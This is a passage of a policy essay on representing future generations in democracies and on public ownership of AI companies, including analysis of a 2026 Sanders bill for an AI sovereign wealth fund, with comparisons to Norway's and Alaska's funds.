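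Some decisions about AI would be much easier for a later government to undo than others. It could lift a ban on training large models within weeks, though people would have permanently lost any benefits they would have gained from the technology in the meantime. It could not recall a model's weights once they had been available for anyone to download. Jefferson's objection therefore applies to AI developers at least as much as to governments, because a company that releases the weights of a dangerous model makes a decision for later voters that their legislature cannot reverse.

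## Offices and laws that represent future generations

The Dutch delta commissioner plans for later generations only on water. Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales have each created a body to protect future generations' interests across a much wider range of policy. Israel's commission lasted five years, and Hungary's ombudsman lost his independence in less than four. Finland's parliamentary committee has existed since 1993 but decides very little, and public bodies in Wales may reject the Welsh commissioner's recommendations.

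### Why democracies neglect people not yet born

Democracies hold that people should have a say in the laws that bind them, but many laws also bind people who do not exist yet. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, traces the resulting presentism to four sources:

- People prefer what is near to what is distant, and a government that responds to voters writes this preference into law.
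- By long tradition, democrats hold that the people a law affects are the best judges of it. In practice this gives weight only to those who can already speak.
- Officials hold power for a limited time and want results before they leave.
- Older voters are numerous, so laws tend to favour them. American workers, for instance, pay for today's pensions but cannot expect a proportionate return.

Thompson thinks presentism has a benefit, because a government that answers to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice a generation for a utopian plan. Autocrats face less opposition when they ask for sacrifices, but *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) finds no evidence that they use this freedom to benefit later generations.

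When voters imprudently neglect their own old age, a politician can appeal to their self-interest. That appeal fails when the people making the sacrifice will die before the benefit arrives. Love of children and grandchildren motivates people to look a few decades ahead, but it weakens with each further generation. Future people may well be richer than we are, but Thompson argues that wealth would not compensate them for irreversible damage.

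It is also hard to say whom a bad policy harms. Large policies change who is born, because they affect who meets whom and when people have children. Someone born in 2150 into a depleted world could not complain that an old energy policy had made her worse off, because under a different policy she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Thompson asks present citizens to protect the democratic process rather than the welfare of particular people. As trustees, they would leave later citizens at least as much power to govern themselves as citizens have today. A legislature that took this view of AI would ask whether later voters could still change course. It would reject a system that permanently entrenched one government or company, even if that system made everyone rich.

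### When governments do invest for the long term

Democracies differ greatly in how much they are willing to invest in the future (Jacobs 2016, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*). *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs 2011) describes three obstacles to such investment. Voters pay little attention to politics, so they may notice a new tax and punish the government without noticing what the tax is for. Long-term effects are difficult to predict. Interest groups would usually rather push a cost onto someone else than accept it now in return for a later benefit.

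In a lecture on the book, Boston turns these into conditions for success. Politicians invest when they feel secure in office, when they expect large returns for society, and when institutions limit how far the groups that bear the burden can shift it elsewhere.

Canada's pension reform is an example. In 1995 the plan's chief actuary projected that its fund would run out by 2015, and that contributions would have to rise from under 6 percent of covered earnings to about 14 percent by 2030. In 1997 the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions to 9.9 percent by 2003 and invest the surplus. The forecast was credible, and the governing Liberals faced a divided opposition. The agreement was also hard to undo, because major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population.

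The development of AI is much harder to predict than the demand for pensions. An actuary can closely estimate how many people will retire in 2030, whereas forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A government that asked voters to pay for a long AI project, or to give up the benefits of a faster one, could not estimate the return as reliably as it could for a pension reform.

### Four institutions

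| | Israel | Hungary | Finland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Commission for Future Generations | Ombudsman for future generations | Committee for the Future | Future Generations Commissioner |
| Began work | 2001 | 2008 | 1993 | 2016 |
| Who chooses the members | Speaker of parliament, from a committee's shortlist | Parliament, by two-thirds | Parliament, from its own members | Welsh ministers |
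| Main powers | Opinions on bills, access to information | Investigations, court action | Reports, reply to the government's report on the future | Advice, reviews, recommendations |
| Resources | A line in parliament's budget | About 35 staff at first | 17 members and a small secretariat | About 20 staff and roughly £1.6 million a year |
| What happened to it | No new commissioner after 2006 | Became a deputy's post in 2012 | Permanent since 2000 | Still operating |

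In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy distinguishes between insulating devices, which move decisions to independent bodies such as central banks, and constraining devices, which deter politicians from breaking rules such as constitutional debt limits. The four institutions in the table are weaker than either because they mostly leave decisions with the usual authorities and try to influence those decisions through advice, publicity and, in Hungary's case, lawsuits.

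### How Israel and Hungary weakened their own offices

Israel's commission had extensive rights in the Knesset, the country's parliament. Its founding law, the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), required parliamentary staff to send the commissioner every bill. He could attend any committee meeting, but he needed the chair's permission for secret sessions. If he found that a bill was especially relevant to future generations, the committee had to invite him to the debate and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A summary of that opinion went to the whole Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from public bodies, but ministers could refuse on grounds such as national security.

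*Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, 2017) describes the right to enough time as perhaps the commissioner's greatest power, because it let him delay legislation. The power was weaker in law than that suggests, since the committee's chair decided how much time was reasonable. The commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, said he rarely used it, and then only behind the scenes, because delays risked antagonising everyone. This makes it hard to say which laws he changed. The commission's own account, hosted by the World Future Council (2016), also mentions a power to initiate bills, but the 2001 law does not include one.

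When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later repealed the law. Members complained about the cost and thought the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One said it had failed to separate facts from moral judgements, which were the members' responsibility.

The law had protected the commissioner better than it had protected his office. The Speaker could dismiss him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only with a committee's consent. But the law required the Speaker to appoint a successor before the old term ended only "as far as possible", and the commission's money came from the Knesset's own budget. Members who disliked the commission could therefore wait for the commissioner's term to end instead of dismissing him.

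Hungary's ombudsman had stronger powers over a narrower subject, mainly the environment. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public, call on polluters to stop, and take part in court cases. In one case he opposed a straw-burning power plant planned near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site.

In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to write a new constitution by itself. In January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, and Fülöp became one of the commissioner's deputies. The deputy for future generations can propose an investigation, but the commissioner decides whether to open it. Fülöp resigned later in 2012.

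The same reform cut short the term of Hungary's data protection ombudsman. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that this had broken EU law, which requires an independent data protection authority. No European law required an independent ombudsman for future generations, so Fülöp had no similar protection. A treaty between states might give an AI inspectorate some security that a national law cannot, although a ruling could come too late to put its head back in office, as it did for the data protection ombudsman.

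The deputy's post has been of some use. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people dig wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy had opposed the law, and the judges relied on the constitutional duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. In this case, the court's power to enforce that duty mattered more than the deputy's rank.

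### Finland's committee and the Welsh Act

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future during a deep recession. Once in each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on long-term questions, and the committee writes parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technology, but it rarely handles bills, and it would be hard to name a law that exists because of it. Its modest role has probably helped it survive. Its members also belong to other committees, so they are not outsiders telling parliament what to do, and because the committee cannot block anything, parties have little reason to fight over it.

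The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, such as a prosperous Wales and a healthier Wales, and requires public bodies to set their own objectives for reaching them. These bodies must consider long-term needs, try to prevent problems, and involve the people affected. The Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A public body must publish its response to the recommendations and follow them unless it has a good reason not to, or prefers another way of achieving the same aim.

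Supporters of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act often cite the Welsh Government's decision not to build an M4 relief road around Newport, which would have cost about £1.4 billion. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner, argued that the plan contradicted the Act. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although the planning inspector had recommended it. Howe's opposition may have helped, but Drakeford gave the cost and the damage to protected wetlands as his reasons, and he might have made the same decision without the Act.

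Official reviews of the Act have been mixed. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament found that short funding cycles and a confusing set of overlapping partnerships were holding public bodies back. The Welsh government was partly to blame, because it had asked these bodies to think about future generations while often funding them for only a year at a time. In 2025 the Auditor General, who checks whether public bodies follow the Act, reported that it had influenced some decisions but was not driving the system-wide change its drafters intended.

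Enforcement is the main weakness. Neither the commissioner nor the Auditor General can fine a public body or overturn its decision. The courts have given citizens little help either. When campaigners tried to use the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused in 2019 to let the case go ahead. She thought the Act was too vague and aspirational for a court to enforce in that way.

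The Act also applies only to public bodies. A similar law in a larger country would require a public AI laboratory to explain how its plans served later generations. It would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic unless the legislature extended the duty to private companies. This gives public ownership an advantage over private ownership, but only a small one if the laboratory could publish its explanation and leave its plans unchanged.

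### An experiment with a spokesperson for the future

Researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether it helps to have someone present who speaks for later generations. In 2014 they put 180 students into 60 groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five, with each group representing a generation. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share the one it chose. The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen (Option A) or 2,700 yen (Option B). Choosing A gave a group 900 yen more but reduced both sums by 900 yen for the groups after it. If every group chose A, the third received only 1,800 yen, compared with 2,700 yen if every group chose B.

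In 35 of the groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This member still received a share of the present group's money, so representing later groups was against his or her financial interest.

| | Groups without a spokesperson | Groups with a spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 25 | 35 |
| Chose the sustainable option | 7 (28%) | 21 (60%) |
| Average discussion time | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

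The spokesperson's own vote explains only part of the difference. In groups with a spokesperson, 54 percent of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable option, while 72 percent of people in groups without one favoured the selfish option. The effect came from groups in which at least one member had scored as less cooperative on a separate test. When all three members were cooperative, about half the groups chose the sustainable option, with or without a spokesperson.

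The effect is large, but the evidence is weaker than the number of groups, 60, suggests. There were only twelve chains, and the groups did not decide independently because each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The students may have been trying to please the professors who ran the experiment. They could also see their successors in the waiting room, whereas real future generations cannot be seen. The spokesperson was one person in three, a far larger share than any commissioner has in a parliament. In a version of the game run in Bangladesh, the spokesperson made no difference among city dwellers.

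In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested a version without a spokesperson, asking individuals to take the next generation's position before making their own choice. This also led to more sustainable choices. The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the idea in planning workshops, where some residents spoke for the people of 2060. The method is inexpensive and a legislature could try it in its own committees, but nobody has shown that it works on politicians who face an election.

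### Longtermist institutional reform

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future matters enormously, because most of the people our actions could affect have not been born yet. The philosophers Tyler John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, apply it to government. They divide the causes of political short-termism into poor information about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and institutions that reward quick results. They propose four reforms:

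- **Research institutes** inside government would report on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies. They would set their own agenda, and professional associations might choose their researchers.
- **Futures assemblies** would be permanent citizens' assemblies of 50 to 250 people, who would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years and might earn as much as legislators.
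- **Posterity impact statements** would set out the long-term effects of proposed laws. Legislators might have to offset the expected harm, for example by paying an insurance premium.
- **An upper house for future generations** would have to approve every law, as would the ordinary lower house. Most of its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts.

Members of the upper house would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions turned out decades later. The members serving at that later date could set the pensions, knowing their successors would judge them in turn. John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and want to start with the other three reforms, which they think governments could adopt immediately.

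They also expect modest reforms to last longer. They think the Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest that offices with a veto or similarly decisive powers are still too partisan to survive an election. But the Israeli commissioner had no legal veto, and the government that ended the Hungarian ombudsman's independence was also weakening other checks on its power. The US Office of Technology Assessment, their own example of a successful research body, is also evidence against their view. It produced 750 studies from 1972, and 91 percent of congressional staff in a 1990 survey found its reports useful. Congress abolished it in 1995 even though it had no power over legislation.

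Impact statements for AI would be difficult to write. An official can estimate how much carbon a power station will emit, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate the chance that a future model will escape human control. A government determined to build the model could meet the requirement by choosing a low number. Opponents could still challenge that number, because the statement would be public.

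### Who can speak for the unborn?

Ordinary representatives get their authority from voters who can choose and remove them, but people who do not yet exist can do neither. Thompson accepts this and therefore rejects proposals to reserve seats in parliament for future generations. One proposal would give members of environmental groups a second vote to fill those seats, which would violate political equality. Another would give everyone a second vote, but the government would then have to decide which parties really cared about the future.

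He prefers trustees outside the legislature, either an expert commission or a citizens' assembly, without the power to make final decisions. They might suspend a law that seriously threatened later citizens' ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would have to review the suspension. They would resemble a guardian who speaks for a small child in court, where the child has not chosen the guardian but the judge still decides the case. This reasoning supports an office that advises or delays, but not John and MacAskill's upper house, which could reject any law that living voters' representatives had passed.

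Critics also say that nobody knows what future people will want. Thompson agrees that we cannot know whether they will want national parks or need renewable fuels, but he is confident that they will not want foul air or chronic disease. Whatever they want, they will need a way to decide together, so he would have trustees protect that ability above all. For AI, protecting that ability gives trustees more guidance than guessing at preferences. A trustee could not know whether people in 2126 would see a long delay in AI development as wise caution or as decades of needless illness. But the trustee could oppose steps that would stop those people from deciding for themselves, such as giving an AI system control that nobody could later withdraw.

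The third worry is that today's political factions will invoke future generations to win their own arguments. Environmental groups dominate much of the field, although later generations will also need houses, energy and new medicines. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. If each counted equally, almost any claim about their interests would outweigh the interests of everyone alive. A company or government that wanted to race towards superintelligence could use this argument as easily as one that wanted to stop.

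John and MacAskill partly address this. They would choose assembly members by lot, which makes it harder for parties or donors to pick them, and have two houses that check each other, with a constitution protecting the basic rights of present and future people. Thompson would let trustees speak only about the democratic process, which gives them less room to promote a favourite policy. These safeguards still depend on who runs the system. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, supports offices for future generations but thinks each country needs its own design. In Wales, for instance, ministers appoint the commissioner who reviews their work, which would be much riskier in a country with weaker courts and press.

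### The UN declaration

By 2010, when Thompson was writing, member states had blocked every formal proposal at the United Nations for a guardian of future generations. On 22 September 2024 they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to consider the interests of future generations in their decisions, make more use of scientific forecasting, and cooperate across government on long-term problems. They also committed to using new technologies for the benefit of future generations while reducing the risks.

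The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations is not legally binding, and it created no body to hold states to their promises. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a special envoy for future generations, but the states only took note of the idea. They agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

The UN has followed up faster on AI, through the Global Digital Compact, a separate annex to the same pact. In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on the compact by establishing a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and the dialogue can inform governments but cannot restrict what a country or company builds.

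The European Commission has made one of its members responsible for fairness between generations and promised a strategy for it. The Commission's president announced the post five days before the UN vote on the declaration, although the post is sometimes treated as a result of the declaration. Elsewhere, political conditions have become less favourable. Averchenkova and colleagues describe how wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have moved attention and money towards defence and away from international cooperation.

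## Public ownership of AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company can vote at shareholder meetings and collect part of the profits, whereas a commissioner for future generations can only give advice. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the American public half of every large AI company. The Trump administration had already begun to buy into private firms, and by November it held stakes in 41, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

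### Degrees of control

| Form | What the government gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting or passive stake | Part of the profits, with little or no say | The American government's 9.9 percent of Intel |
| Voting stake | Part of the profits, votes and perhaps board seats | Its 61 percent of General Motors after the 2009 rescue |
| Wealth fund | Stakes in many companies under one manager, with or without votes | Norway's oil fund |
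| Compulsory direction | Power to give orders to a private company | The Defense Production Act |
| Full nationalisation | All the shares and every decision | France's takeover of its large banks in 1982 |

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its power over that company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to convert $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into Intel shares, which are a passive investment, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*. The shares carry votes, but the government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel it holds only a "golden share", but this lets it veto some company decisions.

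The administration used its influence at US Steel to keep a plant in Granite City, Illinois, running. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, count this as a success because officials protected union jobs within months. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls the plant unprofitable and warns that politicians could similarly pressure an AI company over what its models may say.

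A government can also direct a company it does not own. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, lets the President require companies to prioritise national defence orders. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, predicted that the Act could apply to AI in substantial ways. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Act, and reportedly suggested that it would let him obtain the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. He did not invoke it at the time, and the Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

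The Act would probably not let a president take over a whole company, because Congress let its powers of requisition lapse in 1953. A year before that, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Nationalising an AI company against its will would therefore almost certainly need a new law. In October 2026 Trump said he might consider stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising them, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

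### How Norway and Alaska share oil income

Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990. The state puts its petroleum income into the fund, which invests the money abroad. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, governments may spend an average, over good and bad years, of no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which is now 3 percent. If the fund earns that much, its capital keeps its value, and Norwegians born after the oil has run out will benefit as much each year as people do now. The money goes into the ordinary budget and is not paid to individuals. The guideline is a political agreement that a later parliament could drop.

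Alaska's voters amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund and to forbid spending the capital. The ban preserves the capital for later generations, but the constitution does not protect the investment earnings, from which the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must appropriate money for the dividend each year. The legislature now draws 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years and spends most of it on public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and its size is a regular issue in elections.

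Shares in AI companies differ from oil in several ways that matter for such a fund:

- Norway and Alaska owned the oil before anyone pumped it. AI companies already have owners, so a government has to buy their shares, accept them as a gift or take them.
- A barrel of oil brings in cash when someone buys it. A share brings in cash only if the company pays a dividend or the fund sells the share, and many AI companies make no profit.
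- Norway spreads its oil money over more than 7,000 companies, so that a collapse in one industry cannot ruin it. A fund that held only AI shares would put all its money into one industry.
- Oil runs out, which is why people who pump it now should save for those who come later. AI companies could grow for decades or lose most of their value in a few years, and nobody knows which to expect.

The strongest reason to save AI shares for later generations is that AI may replace much human work. People who could no longer earn a living from their labour would then need income from capital, but most people own very little capital.

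### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would impose a 50 percent tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The company would lose no cash, but each existing owner's stake would halve. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes could not outvote it.

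The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That would include Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The text does not exempt foreign firms, but it does not explain how the Treasury would collect a 50% stake in a Taiwanese chipmaker.

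Companies such as Alphabet and Amazon would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part. That is very little time to divide some of the largest companies in the world, whose search engines, shops and AI models run on the same computers. Read literally, the bill would also forbid any company with a non-AI business from owning part of an AI company, so Microsoft could not keep its stake in OpenAI.

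The tax that Sanders calls "one-time" would continue in a milder form, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 million from new investors. The company is now worth $1.1 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $500 million to $550 million. The new investors' shares are worth the $100 million they paid, so the earlier private owners' stake has fallen from $500 million to $450 million, a loss equal to half the money raised. Those owners would have a strong reason to prefer borrowing, and a company with more debt is more likely to fail. The rule also covers shares given to employees, which are a large part of pay at AI companies.

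An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of some other agencies, so this protection might not survive a challenge.

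The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would vote the fund's shares, publish its votes every quarter and place as many directors on each board as its stake allowed. These directors could pursue the five goals even when doing so cost the other shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. With half the votes, the Commission could block a shareholder resolution alone but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

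The Commission could not use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. This rule guards against a state-run cartel, but it might also stop the Commission from making OpenAI and Anthropic both delay a dangerous type of model. If it voted for a delay at only one, the other could pull ahead.

The bill has not advanced and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto a new version. Companies would also challenge such a law in court. The Constitution lets Congress tax but requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so judges would have to decide whether a tax of half a company is a taking.

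### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value from share prices in June 2026. The bill would make 5 percent of that value available each year, less the cost of running the fund. The United States has about 340 million residents, so before those costs the payment would be:

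0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million = about $1,030 per resident

| Amount paid out each year | Fund worth $7 trillion | After the shares halve in value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, as in the bill | $1,030 | $515 |
| 3 percent, as in Norway | $618 | $309 |

The bill bases each payment on the average of the fund's month-end values over a single year. If the shares halved in the middle of the year, that year's payment would be about $770, and the next year's would drop to $515. With Alaska's five-year average, the payment for the first full year after the fall would still be about $930, which would give families and Congress more time to adjust.

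These shares could realistically fall sharply. In November 2026, Nvidia's market value fell by about $1.5 trillion in less than two weeks after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. It regained $952 billion on the day the board reinstated him (Common Dreams, 2026). A fund that owned half of Nvidia would have lost about $750 billion and recovered less than two-thirds of that.

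A bigger problem is where the cash would come from. Sanders expects the companies to pay it as dividends, though he acknowledges that many are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private owners would get the same dividend per share as the fund, so sending the fund $350 billion would require the companies to pay out $700 billion in all, nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Wilkins and Tucker support the idea of a fund but expect dividends only in the tens of billions. At $50 billion, each resident would get about $147 a year.

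The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. The bill provides only that no payment may *require* a sale, although Roll Call reported that it forbids sales. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes regular sales and argues that the fund is large enough to keep its influence over the companies. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years. It would still be a powerful shareholder, but it could no longer block a resolution alone. Later generations would own less of the companies than the first recipients did, and would be worse off unless share prices rose by more than 5 percent a year.

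Congress would also have to appropriate the money every year, because the bill only authorises the payments. Under the same arrangement, the Nuclear Waste Fund has built up more than $40 billion that nobody can spend.

### OpenAI's offer

Some of the companies have themselves proposed public ownership on a smaller scale. In a policy paper earlier in 2026, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not expect that to happen. In July the press reported that he had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026).

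If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $147 per US resident, and paying out 5 percent of that stake each year would give each resident about $7. The stake could be worth much more to the company politically. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, expects a small stake could work as "political insurance", since it would cost a company less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* also suggests that some executives would welcome the state as a shareholder, because taxpayers might then support the company if it got into trouble.

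### The case for public stewardship

The argument from consent is that a few companies are changing how everyone works and communicates without having asked anyone. Wilkins and Tucker point out that voters do not elect OpenAI's board and cannot decide whether a model should favour accuracy or keep people using it for longer. Thierer would answer that voters can use taxes and general regulation, which need no public shares. That is true of the large questions, since Congress could forbid a type of model by law, as Sanders has separately proposed for superintelligence. Ownership helps most with decisions that are too detailed or too quick for a statute, such as how long to test a new model. But voters would then be relying on commissioners they had not elected either.

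Supporters also argue that public owners would be more accountable. Directors normally answer to shareholders, whereas the Commission would answer to Congress and publish its votes. But its reports could leave out the companies' confidential information, which most of the important decisions about a new model involve, so voters would not always learn why the Commission voted as it did. A regulator that can demand documents and publish its findings might inform them better.

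The third argument concerns risk. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to seize the companies without paying for them. He relies partly on statements from people in the industry, including a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. According to Ackerman, a bill that Anthropic drafted would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. It is still striking that Anthropic itself proposed when regulators could block its models.

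If AI puts everyone at risk, everyone has a claim to decide whether to take that risk. But changing a model's owner does not make it safer, and a state in a military race might take greater risks than a company. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people at risk. Bostrom's plan to sell shares worldwide would at least give some people elsewhere a stake.

Another problem with Ackerman's demand for seizure without payment is that it would take people's retirement savings along with the founders' fortunes. Companies linked to AI make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, which tens of millions of people hold through their retirement savings. Sanders's tax would also reduce those savings, but by less. It could cost an index fund up to a quarter of its value, though probably much less, because it would apply only to the companies' AI business.

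The last argument for public ownership is that AI companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations that other people wrote. The Sanders bill therefore calls AI a "public resource". The best reply is that people have always learned from earlier work without owing a share of their income to everyone who contributed to it. Defenders can answer that no human student copies millions of books and sells the result worldwide. Even so, the argument is a stronger case for paying authors than for Sanders's fund, because the fund would give a novelist whose books trained a model the same $1,030 as someone who had never published anything, and would give a novelist in Nigeria nothing.

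### The case against

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in AI companies to a referee who owns part of one team. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that if the public fund gained whenever Nvidia's value rose, its managers would want more chip sales as much as any private investor, and the government would have a reason to weaken the rules that limited sales. Households could feel the same pressure, since in the worked example a decision to halt a dangerous model could halve the companies' share prices and cost a family of four about $2,060 a year.

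The two sides draw opposite lessons from Norway. Schneier on Security holds that oil wealth has made the Norwegian government reluctant to act on climate change. Wilkins and Tucker reply that the same government has told its fund to press every company it invests in to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Both can be right, because the fund has small holdings in thousands of foreign companies, and Norway loses little if it annoys one of them. The state's dependence on oil comes mainly from petroleum taxes and its two-thirds stake in Equinor, the national oil company. Sanders's fund would be more like the Equinor stake, because it would own half of a few domestic companies that pay for popular benefits.

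Schneier and his co-author prefer a tax on the energy that data centres use, together with public models such as Apertus. But a tax, like shares, gives the government a financial interest in the industry's growth. The 21 percent American tax on company profits already works much like a non-voting stake of the same size. Owning shares would make the government's conflict of interest worse, because share prices reflect decades of expected profits and fall at once when a regulator acts.

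Kalash proposes separating the roles. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, independent regulators and courts would enforce the law, and the government would give up most or all of its votes. The companies would get no protection from competition law or liability and no preference in public contracts. These rules are sensible, but they would leave the government without the control that Sanders wants, because the more it keeps its shareholding apart from its politics, the less it can use the shares to steer the companies.

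Critics also expect officials to reward their friends. Thierer cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on state-owned firms that politicians use for patronage and campaign money. He also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares until its own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. Kahn thought that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with that of existing companies. But the Board never owned an airline, so its history is at least as much evidence against the regulation that Thierer recommends in place of ownership.

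CBS News reports that the Trump White House was instrumental in Huang's return to Nvidia, although Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Trump owned Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, but the government owned none, so favouritism does not depend on public ownership. Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares, as it supervises regulators. They concede that a president could use the shares to enrich his family, and that some politicians would use public funds to fight environmental standards, as a bill in Alaska proposes.

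They still reject waiting for a better government. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender and investor, began under Herbert Hoover in 1932, and Franklin Roosevelt later used it to pay for housing, energy and preparations for war. An institution created by a bad government can pass to a good one, but the reverse can also happen, and a fund meant to last for generations would eventually be run by people its founders would not have trusted.

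Public ownership could also make a bailout more likely, since a government finds it harder to let a company fail when half the loss falls on its own citizens. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but payments to the public would shrink if the shares lost value, so Sanders's office is only partly right that the companies would bear any losses. The bill forbids using the fund's money for rescues, but a later Congress could use other money. Kalash would rule out automatic rescues and have companies place essential model infrastructure in escrow, so that public services could keep running after a bankruptcy.

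*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and run their models for public benefit. This would cost far less than buying them at today's prices, but the public would take on the running costs of businesses that investors had judged unable to support themselves.

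The last objection is that public control would drive out the people who know how to build AI. The Washington Examiner expects talented staff to leave for countries where they can still pursue profits. This is a real danger if employees' shares lose much of their value, as they would under Sanders's bill. But a government can own a company without running it. The US government removed General Motors' chief executive in 2009, left car design to the company's managers and sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. People who think AI companies are moving too fast may even accept slower development, though much less readily if the safety researchers left first.

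### State power and corporate power

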